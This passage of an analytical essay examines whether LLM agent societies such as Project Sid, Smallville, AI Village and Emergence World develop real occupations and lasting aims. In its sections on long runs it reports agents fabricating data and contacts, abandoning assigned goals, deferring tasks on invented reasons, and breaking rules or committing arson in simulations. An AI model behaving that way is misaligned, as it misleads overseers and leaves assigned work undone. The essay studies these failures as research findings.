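| Instruction to keep the subgoal unless the agent has none or has accomplished it | Yes | Makes subgoals last |

The last line of the prompt bears most directly on whether the agents had persistent projects. The program repeated the prompt 120 to 240 times for each agent in 20 minutes, and each time the default was to keep the current subgoal. The exception was for accomplished subgoals, but ensuring a stable food supply is never really finished, so an agent that happened to phrase its first subgoal that way could stay a farmer just by following the instruction. An agent whose subgoal was to mine some wood for a shelter would soon need a new one.

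The ban on builders probably had a practical purpose. Altera says its agents' poor spatial reasoning limits their ability to construct buildings. But its list of roles includes builders, who mostly crafted fences. Some agents may have ignored the ban, but more likely GPT-4o labelled agents as builders when their subgoals mentioned construction. One published subgoal, for instance, is to gather wood, stone and iron for "building and upgrading structures".

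The wording of the ban also matters. The designers could have just told the agents that they couldn't build, but they added that the agents should not choose to *be* builders, which implied that each agent was choosing what to be. A model that has just read this is more likely to answer with a line of work, such as farming, than with a single errand.

Instructions of this kind are common in the field. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version updated in September 2026, audited 576 simulations of groups of language-model agents. Six models judged whether each simulation's instructions steered agents towards the result the researchers were looking for, and flagged 50.6% of the simulations. Studies of collaboration and division of labour did worse, with only 27.8% passing. The models' verdicts agreed only moderately with a human judge's, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Under the audit's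 rules, though, an explicit order to avoid something counts as steering, and Altera's prompt contains one.

The audit also shows how to test whether such a line matters. In an earlier simulation of fake news, researchers had told the agents to show confirmation bias. When the auditors deleted that instruction and reran the simulation, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. Altera could have deleted the instruction to keep the same subgoal and counted how many farmers were still farming after 20 minutes, but it reports no such run.

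Still, the prompt contains no instruction to do something different from the neighbours. The designers encouraged each agent to settle on something and stay with it, but 30 agents could all have become farmers without violating any part of the prompt.

### Why identical agents took up different work

Altera found that the agents specialized only if they had the social awareness module, which lets them form profiles of one another's goals and intentions. When Altera removed it, most agents had similar roles at any given moment, and those roles kept changing.

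The occupations probably arose because the agents responded to what others were already doing. At the start their prompts are nearly identical, and chance differences in the model's output lead one agent to announce that it will farm. Its expressive trait makes the announcement more likely. The announcement is then included in the other agents' prompts. When a prompt contains both the goal of an efficient village and the information that several people are already farming, the model may suggest mining. Once an agent starts mining, the instruction to keep its subgoal helps keep it mining, which gives others a reason to do something else.

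The runs without the module support this explanation. They suggest that random variation in the model's output doesn't spread agents across jobs by itself, since those runs had random variation too. They also suggest that telling agents to keep a subgoal isn't enough to make a role last, since the roles drifted even though that instruction was presumably still in the prompt. These runs are the experiment's best evidence for emergence because they show that the variety of jobs depended on contact between agents and didn't come from any single agent's description.

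It is less clear which aspect of the contact mattered. The module also tracks how other agents feel about the agent, so removing it took away more than a list of who was doing what. A more precise experiment would keep the module and falsify the summaries. If a newcomer received a summary listing all 29 others as farming when they were all mining, and the newcomer took up mining, the explanation would hold.

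Later work on conversation gives some reason to doubt that copies of one model readily come to behave differently from one another. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had language models plan a project, such as a food delivery app, in 208 group chats without assigned roles. In most chats the prompt gave only the agent's name and the names of the others. Two other models then coded each message for behaviours such as leading, agreeing and making small talk, and these codes formed a profile of each agent. The study compared the profiles by cosine similarity, where a value near 1 means the agents behaved alike.

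| Group | Average similarity between agents |
|---|---|
| Seven different models | 0.56 |
| Seven different models, shown one another's real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of one model | 0.85 |
| Different models with an empty prompt | 0.89 |

In the chats El Kandoussi measured, copies of the same model talked much more alike than different models did. Altera's villagers were all copies of one model with one description, so they should have talked alike too, but agents that talk alike can still do different jobs. Each villager also had a current subgoal, a sentence that the program saved and put back into the agent's next prompt, and the chats had nothing like it. Because the program kept this record, a small early difference between two villagers could grow.

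In both studies, the presence of other agents mattered. When El Kandoussi ran the same models alone, only 4.2% of messages showed any of the coded behaviours, compared with 64.3% in groups. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since an agent running alone has no colleague to agree with.

### Measuring the variety of roles

To compare villages, Altera calculated the entropy of the roles, a measure of how evenly agents are spread across them:

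H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents in role *i*, and the sum runs over all roles. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. If all agents have the same role, the entropy is 0. The maximum for *k* roles is log₂ *k*, which occurs when each role has the same number of agents.

The following table shows the calculation for two invented villages of 30 agents. In the first, each of five roles has a share of 6/30, or 0.2, and contributes −0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.464.

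| Role | Agents, village A | Contribution | Agents, village B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 6 | 0.464 | 24 | 0.258 |
| Miner | 6 | 0.464 | 3 | 0.332 |
| Guard | 6 | 0.464 | 3 | 0.332 |
| Explorer | 6 | 0.464 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineer | 6 | 0.464 | 0 | 0 |
| **Entropy** | | **2.32** | | **0.92** |

Village A resembles Altera's runs with the social module, and village B resembles the runs without it. Entropy separates the two villages well, but it doesn't show whether the same agents stay in the same roles. If every agent in village A changed jobs each minute but each job kept six agents, the entropy would still be 2.32. Altera therefore needed its separate record of each agent's role over time to show that agents kept their roles.

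Entropy also depends on how finely the labelling model distinguishes roles. Altera shows a set of subgoals labelled "Engineer" that are all about automating a farm, and acknowledges that "Farmer" would also have been correct. If GPT-4o labelled 12 of the 24 farmers in village B as engineers for the same reason, the entropy would rise from 0.92 to 1.72, even though no agent had acted differently.

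High entropy also doesn't show that agents coordinated. If each of 30 agents picked one of five jobs at random, the entropy would be about 2.2 on average, nearly the maximum. Coordination should produce an even spread more reliably than random choice does, or a spread that matches what the village needs. A village might do best with 15 farmers and one blacksmith, which would lower its entropy. Altera didn't report whether specialized villages gathered more food or made better tools, so it is hard to tell whether the division of labour was useful.

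*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) tested whether agents depended on each other by running each one alone. In one layout of a cooking game, a pair of agents scored well together, but each could also deliver meals alone, so the score overstated their cooperation. In another layout, which forces the two to work together, neither could deliver anything alone. An isolated villager in Minecraft could probably farm, mine and craft in turn, which suggests that nothing in a 20-minute run forced the agents to divide the work.

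### One sentence changed, different occupations

Altera also ran villages with other community goals. One was to create a military society with advanced technology and strong defences, and another was to create an artistic village with thriving culture, architecture and art. The traits, remembered places and prompt stayed the same. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones.

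This is the cleanest comparison in the study because Altera changed only one sentence, and it is evidence that the designers influenced the agents' occupations. Someone who saw only the military village might think the agents had developed a warlike culture themselves. The comparison resembles the persona experiments on social networks, except that the whole community shared the text that made the difference.

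Altera accurately describes the agents as developing social structures aligned with different objectives. The designers chose the objective, and the model generated jobs that would serve it. The artistic goal didn't mention curators, and a curator is a less obvious addition than a painter to a village with no museum. Even so, in one published example, an explorer's recurring subgoal is to gather unique resources for "the village's museum collection".

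Whether the agents invented these occupations depends on how much the model already associates with the words in their goal. Military societies have scouts in many books and games, and Minecraft itself includes computer-controlled villagers who work as farmers, fishermen and toolsmiths. The model can therefore draw on familiar stories and games for plausible jobs in almost any village a designer describes. This explains less well why a particular agent became the fisher, which seems to have depended on chance and on which jobs the others had taken.

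### A tax revolt and a religion

In two other experiments, the designers supplied the projects more directly. In the first, a written constitution required 25 agents to put 20% of their possessions into community chests at regular intervals as a tax. Altera wrote these agents' occupations in advance, so an agent named Builder_Axel, for example, began with "You are a builder." Three other agents were influencers who campaigned for or against the tax, and a fourth ran the election.

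Halfway through the 20 minutes, the agents voted on amendments based on their own feedback. When the influencers opposed tax, one village lowered its rate from 20% to between 5% and 10%, and the average payment fell to 9%. When Altera froze the constitution, payments stayed level whatever the influencers said, so the law affected what agents paid. But the new rate came from Altera, which had written in its description of Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, that the rate "should be around 5-10%".

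The agents passed this figure on through conversation, feedback, amendment and vote, much as Smallville's residents spread the news of Sam's candidacy. The most independent behaviour in the experiment may have been that of a guard that, in several runs, chose to watch over the chests between tax seasons while everyone else gathered resources. As far as Altera reports, nobody had assigned it that post, though watching over valuables is an obvious thing for a guard to do.

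The second experiment, on religion and culture, placed 500 agents in six towns and the surrounding countryside. Altera made 20 of them priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their descriptions include the line that they "cannot help but continue to invite others". Altera states that it introduced the religion to track how it spread.

Altera counted converts by keyword. An agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" became a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" became an indirect convert. An indirect convert could become a direct one, but no agent could be downgraded or removed from the count. An agent that rejected the Spaghetti Monster by name would therefore count as a direct convert for the rest of the run, and one that mentioned pasta as food might count as an indirect convert. Altera reports that the number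 of converts grew steadily and was still growing after two hours. But a total that can't fall will tend to grow as long as 20 priests keep talking to new people, so the curve shows how far the vocabulary spread and is weak evidence of belief.

The same simulation contained topics that Altera had not planted. A language model summarized the agents' goals and listed recurring themes, including talent shows, meditation circles, vintage fashion and pranks. Agents in the town of Woodhaven often discussed ecology, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. These themes are better evidence than the religion that something arose in the towns. But a language model also wrote the agents' random personalities, so a fondness for pranks may have been in someone's description from the start. Woodhaven's interest in ecology may come partly from its name and from the agents' memory that it lies in a forest.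 One theme on the list, "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", is an error in which agents got stuck on a single resource.

All the findings about culture come from that one run of 500 agents, so nobody can know whether Woodhaven would take up ecology in a second run. Altera also tried more than 1,000 agents, the number in Science Focus's headline, but this overloaded the game server and agents sometimes stopped responding.

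The same question about seeds arises with newer agent societies. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of the agents' discussion site Moltbook, cites research that used the timing of posts to separate human-influenced from autonomous activity and found that people had started many of the site's viral phenomena. Project Sid's designers published the priests' descriptions, so anyone can see where the religion started.

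### What Altera says its agents can't do

Altera acknowledges that its agents have poor spatial skills and lack strong built-in drives. It adds that because the underlying models learned from existing human knowledge, the agents can't show how societal innovations such as democracy, money or systems of communication first arise. In the tax experiment, for example, the voting system and the constitution were in place from the start.

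Human societies had to discover that a group does better when one person makes tools while others grow food. GPT-4o's training data already described jobs such as blacksmith, so Altera's agents only had to distribute familiar jobs among themselves, which Smallville's agents didn't have to do. The experiment can therefore show how a group shares out roles, but not where the idea of a role comes from.

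### Later groups that divided their work

None of the closest successors reran Altera's village, but several examined whether agents divide work without assigned roles. The nearest in setting is *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), which put four copies of Google DeepMind's newest model into a Minecraft world with the single objective of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents wrote programs to control their characters, talked in the game's chat, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

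Ten minutes into the run, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour. Within a minute a second agent, auratian, replied with a different plan, and a third, gyldenia, answered "Copy that!" Soon gyldenia was looking for food, beds and flint, and the fourth agent, bulicame, was digging for diamonds. Meanwhile janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared a portal to the next part of the game.

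Here the chat log records who suggested what, whereas the origin of a role in Altera's village has to be inferred from thousands of separate subgoals. In the log, gyldenia's first job came at least partly from a teammate's plan, and janesick started the discussion without being told to at that point. But the researchers' instructions had given the agents the dragon as a goal and added that "the players decide how to share the work", which assumes that they would share it.

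The roles were also more flexible than those in Altera's village. After gathering food in the early hours, gyldenia destroyed six of the ten crystals that healed the dragon. These agents were not instructed to keep the same subgoal, and they changed jobs as the task changed. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, and they note that the model already had extensive knowledge of Minecraft. Knowledge of how players usually beat the dragon would include which jobs need doing.

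Training can also produce specialization. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, seven separately trained agents played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Without role labels, three became eaters, with 57 to 60 apples each, and three became cleaners and ate none. The seventh hardly moved. Training had changed each copy of the model differently, so the roles were partly in the models themselves, whereas in Altera's village they existed only in the text that the program supplied.

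*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) comes closer to Altera's question because it compared agents with identical skills to agents with complementary ones. Both groups settled into a stable division of labour without central coordination. The paper's measure of how fixed the division had become levelled off at 0.972 for identical skills and 0.985 for complementary skills, and the complementary group levelled off sooner. This supports Altera's claim that agents can specialize without different starting abilities.

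Specialization seems to be rarer where agents have no common goal. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, classified 90,704 agents on Moltbook by what they did there, and 91% were generalists with no pronounced tendency. Most of the rest were "initiators", who mainly started discussions. The comparison with a village is loose, because 93.5% of the agents were barely active, and an agent that rarely posts has little chance to specialize.

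Smaller groups that run for longer do develop differences. In *OpenLife*, one agent became the hub that others addressed most, another did most of the connecting, and a third stayed on the edge. These are positions in a conversation, however, and an agent can come to hold one without planning to. *TerraLingua* describes keeping behaviour varied as a recurring difficulty in societies of language-model agents, and it gives its agents different stable personality traits, which Altera had deliberately left out of its village.

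## What happens to plans and projects in longer runs

Altera's villagers kept their occupations for 20 minutes, and Smallville ran for two game days. Neither run is long enough to show whether an agent keeps pursuing a goal. People who want something usually return to it after an interruption or setback, but an agent whose project lasts only because the program keeps copying a line into its prompts may lose the project as soon as the copying fails. Longer runs are a harder test because memories accumulate, mistakes have time to spread and other agents keep making suggestions.

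### When retrieval returns half a plan

Tom Moreno remembered what he would discuss at Isabella's party but not whether there was one. Retrieval had returned only part of his plan, which can happen because it scores every entry separately and nothing in the program marks his arrangement to meet Isabella as depending on the invitation. Similarly, Rajiv Patel had heard that Sam was running for mayor but told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election "too closely". Park and colleagues count this as a retrieval failure, although a painter busy with a show might truthfully say the same thing.

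Such lapses become more likely in a longer run because more memories have to fit into the same space in the prompt. Park and colleagues already saw this problem within two days. The greater age of the memories is not the cause. Recency scores are relative, so the most that age can lower a memory's score is the same after two months as after two days.

*Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) makes the same criticism of this whole family of simulations. It says their memory and retrieval rules are often brittle and have trouble keeping the information that decisions depend on.

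Designers can also store the aim separately. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a society of agents with scarce resources, the program keeps each agent's current objective in long-term memory so that it outlasts any single prompt. The objective can come from the platform's initial settings, the agent's own reflection or a human. An objective stored this way should last longer, but its survival then reflects the storage more than the agent. Someone who finds it weeks later would also need a record of which source it came from.

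### When an agent's own output comes back as input

Altera uses a hypothetical villager to explain how a false statement can spread through an agent's behaviour. Someone asks him what he is eating, and the model gives a plausible answer, "a bagel", although he has no food. Later prompts include this answer, so the model treats him as fed and he stops looking for the food he needs to survive.

The same feedback can keep an agent doing one thing for too long. If a prompt lists five rounds of work on oak logs, a sixth round is a likely continuation. This may explain "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", the error on the list of themes from Altera's 500-agent run. The evidence for the syndrome is weak, though. The model that summarized the agents' goals was told it was an expert in "looping errors", among other things, which may have led it to report some. Altera doesn't report how many agents got stuck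 or for how long.

Altera's blog post *What is Project Sid?* calls endless action loops a longstanding problem with agents. It says that letting agents track their activities and condense them into a short memory was crucial in reducing the loops. The action awareness module addresses the bagel problem more directly by comparing an action's expected result with its actual result, so a villager with this module might notice that he had no bagel.

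### How far Altera's explorers got

Altera tested how well agents keep pursuing a single assigned goal by counting how many different items they collected. This count is a common measure of progress in Minecraft because harder items require easier ones. For example, an agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, smelted iron to make that pickaxe, coal to smelt the iron, and a simpler pickaxe to mine the coal.

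Altera started 25 agents with nothing, too far apart to meet, and told them to explore and gather items. After 30 minutes they had an average of 17 different items each. Some had fewer than five, while the best had 30 to 40, which Altera considers comparable to a human player with some experience. Most of the difference came from where they started, since some began in caves and had to find their way out first. Agents without the action awareness module collected fewer items, so part of the full version's apparent ambition came from having an accurate view of what had just happened.

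Altera then ran 49 agents under the same conditions for four hours. They found diamonds after about half an hour. Together they collected about 320 different items, roughly a third of the 1,000 or so in the game, before the count levelled off. Altera says the total reliably stopped near this level in repeated runs, though its chart shows only one run.

The flat line doesn't necessarily mean the agents lost interest, because the count rises only when an agent finds something that none of the 49 has found before. Agents could have gone on mining and fishing for hours without adding to it, or they could have been repeating the same actions in loops. The paper doesn't describe what they did after the count levelled off, so the experiment shows a limit on what they could obtain but doesn't show whether they kept trying.

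The limit also depended on the model. Only GPT-4o, the newest model Altera tried, performed this well. In 2026 the four Gemini 4 Argon agents mentioned earlier worked for more than 27 hours towards killing the Ender Dragon, and succeeded. Their goal had an end point, however, whereas an explorer who has to gather items never finishes, and each new item is harder to get than the last.

### Changing interests and changing habits

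Isabella's interests seem to have drifted toward literature. After other agents had suggested a Shakespeare reading, among other ideas for her party, an interviewer asked whether she liked English literature. She said she was "very interested in literature" and had been looking for ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community. Park and colleagues conclude that other agents' interests had shaped hers over time.

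The question was leading, though, and the researchers found the model too agreeable, so it might have said yes on the first morning, before anyone had mentioned Shakespeare. Asking her the same question at the start would have shown how much of her enthusiasm came from the two days in between. Whatever happened to her interests, she still carried out her own project and held the party.

Agents began having lunch at the bar instead of the cafe, which Park and colleagues attribute to the growing number of places the model had to choose from. They don't report that agents invited or copied one another, so the paper gives no evidence that the habit spread socially. A few agents also walked into shops after closing time because the shops weren't described as closed.

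Researchers now have ways to measure such changes. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating long dialogues between personas, questions each persona about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and again at later points. It converts the answers to embeddings and calculates:

drift at turn *t* = 1 − cosine similarity (answer at turn *t*, answer before the conversation)

If Isabella's answers about what motivates her on day one and day ten had a similarity of, say, 0.7, her drift would be 0.3. The questions about motivation are meant to test whether a persona keeps its own motives or shifts towards generic, socially approved ones, but the score alone doesn't show which has happened. A cafe worker who had discovered Shakespeare through her customers could score the same as one who had turned into a polite assistant, so someone still has to read the answers.

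### How much personas drift

Findings on drift conflict, partly because studies measure different things. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also cites work in which instructions that encouraged debate made personas less stable.

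The topic of a conversation also affects how far a model drifts from its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports on 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several subject areas. The researchers tracked a direction in the model's internal activity that separates its usual helpful-assistant character from others. The model stayed close to that character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further away when a simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed AI self-awareness. The model had no assigned character, so the results bear on Isabella only indirectly.

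*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organizations and also found drift of this kind in long coding sessions. Some models drifted substantially, and neither a model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the drift. Compaction, in which the program replaces a long history with a shorter version, did not reliably undo it. However, the models were reading a session that another model had produced, so the test doesn't show how far each would drift on its own output.

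The best counter-evidence comes from *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), which gave agents the values of particular cultures, based on survey data, and had them discuss 15 topics such as labour, technology and education over many turns. With GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small open model, fewer than 7% of the personas showed substantial drift in their values. The paper distinguishes between keeping a value profile and expressing it in the first place, and the "failure" in its title refers to the second. An agent that seems to have lost its character after a week may never have had it, which is another reason to interview agents on the first morning.

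### Months in the AI Village

Much of the evidence from long runs comes from agents with no invented character. In the AI Village, a public experiment that began in April 2025, each agent has its own computer and access to the internet and a group chat. The organizers assign a new goal every one to four weeks, such as raising money for charity or running an experiment. All these goals are seeded intentions, so the village provides little evidence about where aims come from but good evidence about what happens to them afterwards.

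Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews nine months in which 19 models worked on 16 goals for 20 to 80 hours each. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, and GPT-5 could do the same for weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent about two weeks convinced that faulty software had trapped it, but it was clicking in the wrong place. It published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help", and the organizers had to step in.

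Gemini's trouble resembles Altera's hypothetical bagel example, but it really happened. Gemini had recorded its misclicks in memory as software errors, so it expected the next one to be a software error too. The village had only one copy of each model, with one memory, and Tekofsky asks whether a new copy of Gemini would have developed the same belief. Other agents picked up Gemini's claims and began to doubt their own computers. In a similar case, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents agreed that it existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. After months of such episodes, the organizers removed o3.

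A year after the first charity drive, the organizers repeated it with newer models. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) compares the two.

| Failure in 2025 | Newer models |
|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 left assigned goals for spreadsheets | GPT-5.2 hadn't done so by the end of 2025; in 2026 GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the village's history instead |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro despaired and gave up | Gemini 3 Pro carried on through setbacks |
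| GPT-4.1 kept looping | GPT-5.4 had outgrown this |
| GPT-4o kept "falling asleep" | GPT-5.4 had outgrown this, but Kimi K2.6, a newcomer, sat waiting |
| o3 made up placeholder data and then forgot that it was fake | Gemini 3.1 turned a harmless note into a warning of danger |

The last row shows a kind of drift that persists in better models. Gemini 3.1 noticed agents on other sites talking in circles and noted which threads to avoid. When it later compressed its memory, the note became a list of threads to avoid in order to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Nothing new had happened in between, so the agent's reason for avoiding the threads changed because the model reworded its note.

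Newer agents also stay on task longer, but Tekofsky reports that their effectiveness often drops once they have done the most obvious things. In November 2025 the goal was to start a Substack, a type of online newsletter, and join the blogosphere. According to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a blog post about that period, the agents started their newsletters, but their efforts to join the blogosphere were "spottier". Unlike starting a newsletter, joining a community of writers has no clear point at which an agent can tell it has succeeded.

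Habits can also outlast the goal that produced them. The 2026 agents began the charity drive right after a week of talking to other agents online, and they aimed most of their appeals at AIs, which have no money to give. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents. The commenting was persistent, but it would be odd to call it a persistent project when the assigned aim was to raise money. The agents raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before, though AI Village thinks the main reason for the drop was that fewer people were watching.

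*ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events to agents with standing tasks and finds that they still drop instructions. In one test, the agent had to deliver a daily digest and could choose how long to sleep between updates. An agent running Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, worked normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. In another run, where a timer woke the agent, it decided to "wait until more comments are settled before notification" and missed notifications as a result. Other agents failed because they adapted too little, often keeping their first sleep interval or a poor method for choosing what to report. Feedback during the run corrected some of these failures.

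### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Emergence World, where agents govern themselves and can die, is closer to Smallville. Akkil and colleagues compared five worlds that each began with ten agents. Four ran on a single model each, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models.

| World | Alive on day 15 | What became of its activity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals; 32 new articles in the constitution |
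| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes rose steadily; agents kept up elaborate stories that nothing in the world supported |
| Mixed | 3 | Most votes of all; no agreement on priorities |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; everyone dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes; agents acted but didn't coordinate |

Agents in this world die only if they run out of energy or if the others vote to remove them. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted, so all ten must have run out of energy. They failed at their most basic aim, staying alive, even though no one attacked their society.

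In the mixed world, the surviving agents spent several days preparing for a new member who never appeared. They had passed a proposal to create an agent called Lux, and the town hall had marked it as implemented. The agents then adopted a welcome protocol, passed an act on preserving their history for the newcomer, and published a letter headed "Your Arrival Changes Everything". The world's records also include a custom software tool named after Lux. The project continued because Lux was recorded as coming, much as Altera's villager stops looking for food because he is recorded as having eaten.

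How often agents broke rules also depended on which models they lived among. Agents running on Grok broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, and in 0.4% when they lived among other models. Claude's agents broke no rules in their own world, but did so in 0.04% of their actions in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift. The figures come from one representative run per world. Repeated runs had the same general outcome, but the exact numbers varied. The simulations also used the cheaper models from each company.

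Runs can be longer still in simulated time. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) describes three runs with five agents on a small model. Two lasted 52 simulated weeks, and the third stopped after 50 because the prompt for week 51 had grown to the maximum length. In the original Agentopia, a simulation of long-term life in fictional communities, the program revises each agent's profile once a year, according to *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026). If a character there takes up a new ambition in its second year, a researcher should first check the revised profile, since the ambition may have been added there.

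### No aim, or a poor memory?

Sceptics can take these failures as evidence that the agents never had aims, since someone who wants to raise money for charity doesn't spend weeks on spreadsheets. On this reading, the agents looked committed to a goal while it was prominent in their prompts, then followed something else when that became more prominent.

Some failures to carry out a plan can be explained by poor recall. A man with severe memory loss who misses lunch with a friend may still have wanted to go. Similarly, Tom intended to discuss the election with Isabella even though he couldn't say whether there was a party. If better retrieval would have sent him to the cafe, the problem was his memory, not a lack of intention. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence for this explanation than it might seem, since a newer model may differ in judgement and training as well as in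 how it uses its notes.

Reminding the agent wouldn't distinguish between the two. If a researcher put the invitation back into Tom's prompt and he went to the party, he might have recovered an aim he already had or simply followed a fresh instruction. A better test is what he does when he remembers only half the plan. An agent that still has the aim should try to fill the gap, for instance by asking Isabella whether the party is on. Tom noticed the gap, since he added "if one is happening", but the paper doesn't report that he tried to find out.

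Poor recall is also a weak explanation when the agent clearly knew its goal. The *ReLiveGym* agent that waited for comments to settle knew it was supposed to send notifications, but put them off for a reason it had made up. It showed bad judgement while pursuing an assigned task, as people also do, and this isn't strong evidence against either reading. Bad judgement of this kind is a less convincing explanation for the three weeks of sleep.

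Changes of direction are as hard to interpret as losses. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that when an agent does something unexpected after talking to others, researchers can't reliably tell whether the action is social behaviour or a side effect of wording in the prompt history. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) advises researchers to check that agents' main characteristics stay stable from round to round before calling a new pattern emergent. By that standard, it is too early to describe Isabella's interest in literature as growth.

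The best example of a lasting aim comes from the mixed world. On day 12 Lovely, a Claude agent with the role of community anchor, published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions, with four predictions to be scored later. Lovely cited four earlier papers by the town's inhabitants, including one by Kade, the other Claude agent, and described them as parts of a "cognitive measurement arc". The earlier papers were public, so Lovely could find them again without remembering them. As far as Akkil and colleagues report, nobody assigned this research, and it continued while other agents were stealing, burning buildings and dying. Lovely also laid bricks for a monument to the agents that had died.

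## What changes when memory, planning, personas or goals are removed

Lovely, the agent that kept publishing research while its town fell apart, had a role, a memory, planning tools and neighbours. Observation alone can't show which of these the research depended on, but researchers could test this with an ablation, rerunning the world without each one in turn and checking whether the research still appeared. The best-known ablation of generative agents, from Smallville, used a different method.

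### Five sets of answers

At the end of the two game days, Park and colleagues asked each agent 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections, such as "What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?" and "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" Each agent answered once with its whole memory stream and three more times with some or all of it hidden. For a fifth set of answers, one crowdworker per agent watched a replay of the agent's life, read its memories and answered in its voice. Four workers' answers failed a basic check, and other workers rewrote them.

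Park and colleagues then recruited 100 evaluators online. Each evaluator watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent, could read its memory stream, and saw one question from each category with the answers from all five conditions. Evaluators ranked the conditions from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, the system that Xbox Live uses to rate players.

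| Condition | What the agent could use | Rating (μ) | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Observations, plans, reflections | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflection | Observations, plans | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflection or planning | Observations | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworkers | A person's reading of the agent's life | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No memory, planning or reflection | Nothing from the stream | 21.21 | 0.70 |

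Each removal lowered the rating. All pairs of conditions differed significantly except the two lowest-rated, the crowdworkers and the agent with no stored experience. The crowdworkers are therefore an easy standard to beat, and Park and colleagues intended them only as a check of basic competence.

### What an effect size of 8.16 can mean

Park and colleagues report that the gap between the top and bottom conditions has a Cohen's d of 8.16, which they describe as eight standard deviations. Cohen's d is normally the difference between two averages divided by the spread among individuals, and by convention 0.8 counts as large.

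The σ in the table is the uncertainty in a TrueSkill rating, not the spread among individuals, and it shrinks as more results come in. Recruiting more evaluators with the same opinions would have lowered σ and raised d, even though nobody would have liked the answers any better. The d of 8.16 therefore shows mainly that 100 rankings were enough to tell the two conditions apart.

The number is also hard to reproduce. Dividing the gap of 8.68 by the average σ of 0.71 gives 12.2, and dividing it by the uncertainty of the difference, √(0.72² + 0.70²), gives 8.6. Park and colleagues don't show their calculation.

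TrueSkill's own model gives a more useful estimate. It assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game, with a standard deviation of 4.17 in the default settings. Park and colleagues don't state their settings, but their five ratings average 25.3, close to the default starting value of 25. With the defaults, the gap between top and bottom is about two standard deviations of performance, and the chance that condition A ranks above condition B is:

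Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2 × 4.17² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given value.

| What the researchers hid | Points lost | Estimated chance that the fuller version ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections | 3.01 | 69% |
| Then plans as well | 1.24 | 58% |
| Then observations as well | 4.43 | 77% |
| All three at once | 8.68 | 93% |

The effects are still large overall, and the order of the conditions is well supported, but access to plans improved the answers only a little. The paper tested the loss of plans only in agents that already lacked reflections, so removing plans alone might have had a larger or smaller effect than the table suggests.

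### Why the ranking says little about projects

All the interview answers came from agents that had already run for two days with the full system, so hiding Klaus's plans during an interview did not undo their earlier effects. The planner had sent him to the library, the program had recorded him reading there, and those observations stayed available when the plans were hidden. Park and colleagues call the differences they measured conservative because a town without the component would have developed differently. To learn where projects come from, researchers would need to observe a town that runs without the component.

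The evaluators also judged believability, which is a poor guide to initiative. If Eddy says he will spend tomorrow composing, his answer is believable because it fits his description. If he had said he was giving up music to open a bakery, he would have shown more initiative but might well have ranked lower. None of the questions quoted in the paper gave an agent a chance to start something.

Park and colleagues did not run Smallville with different initial descriptions, so they could not have found whether its social behaviours depended more on those descriptions or on memory and reflection. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* that the behaviours arose "primarily from memory and reflection mechanisms rather than initial prompt specifications".

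### A murder investigation with parts missing

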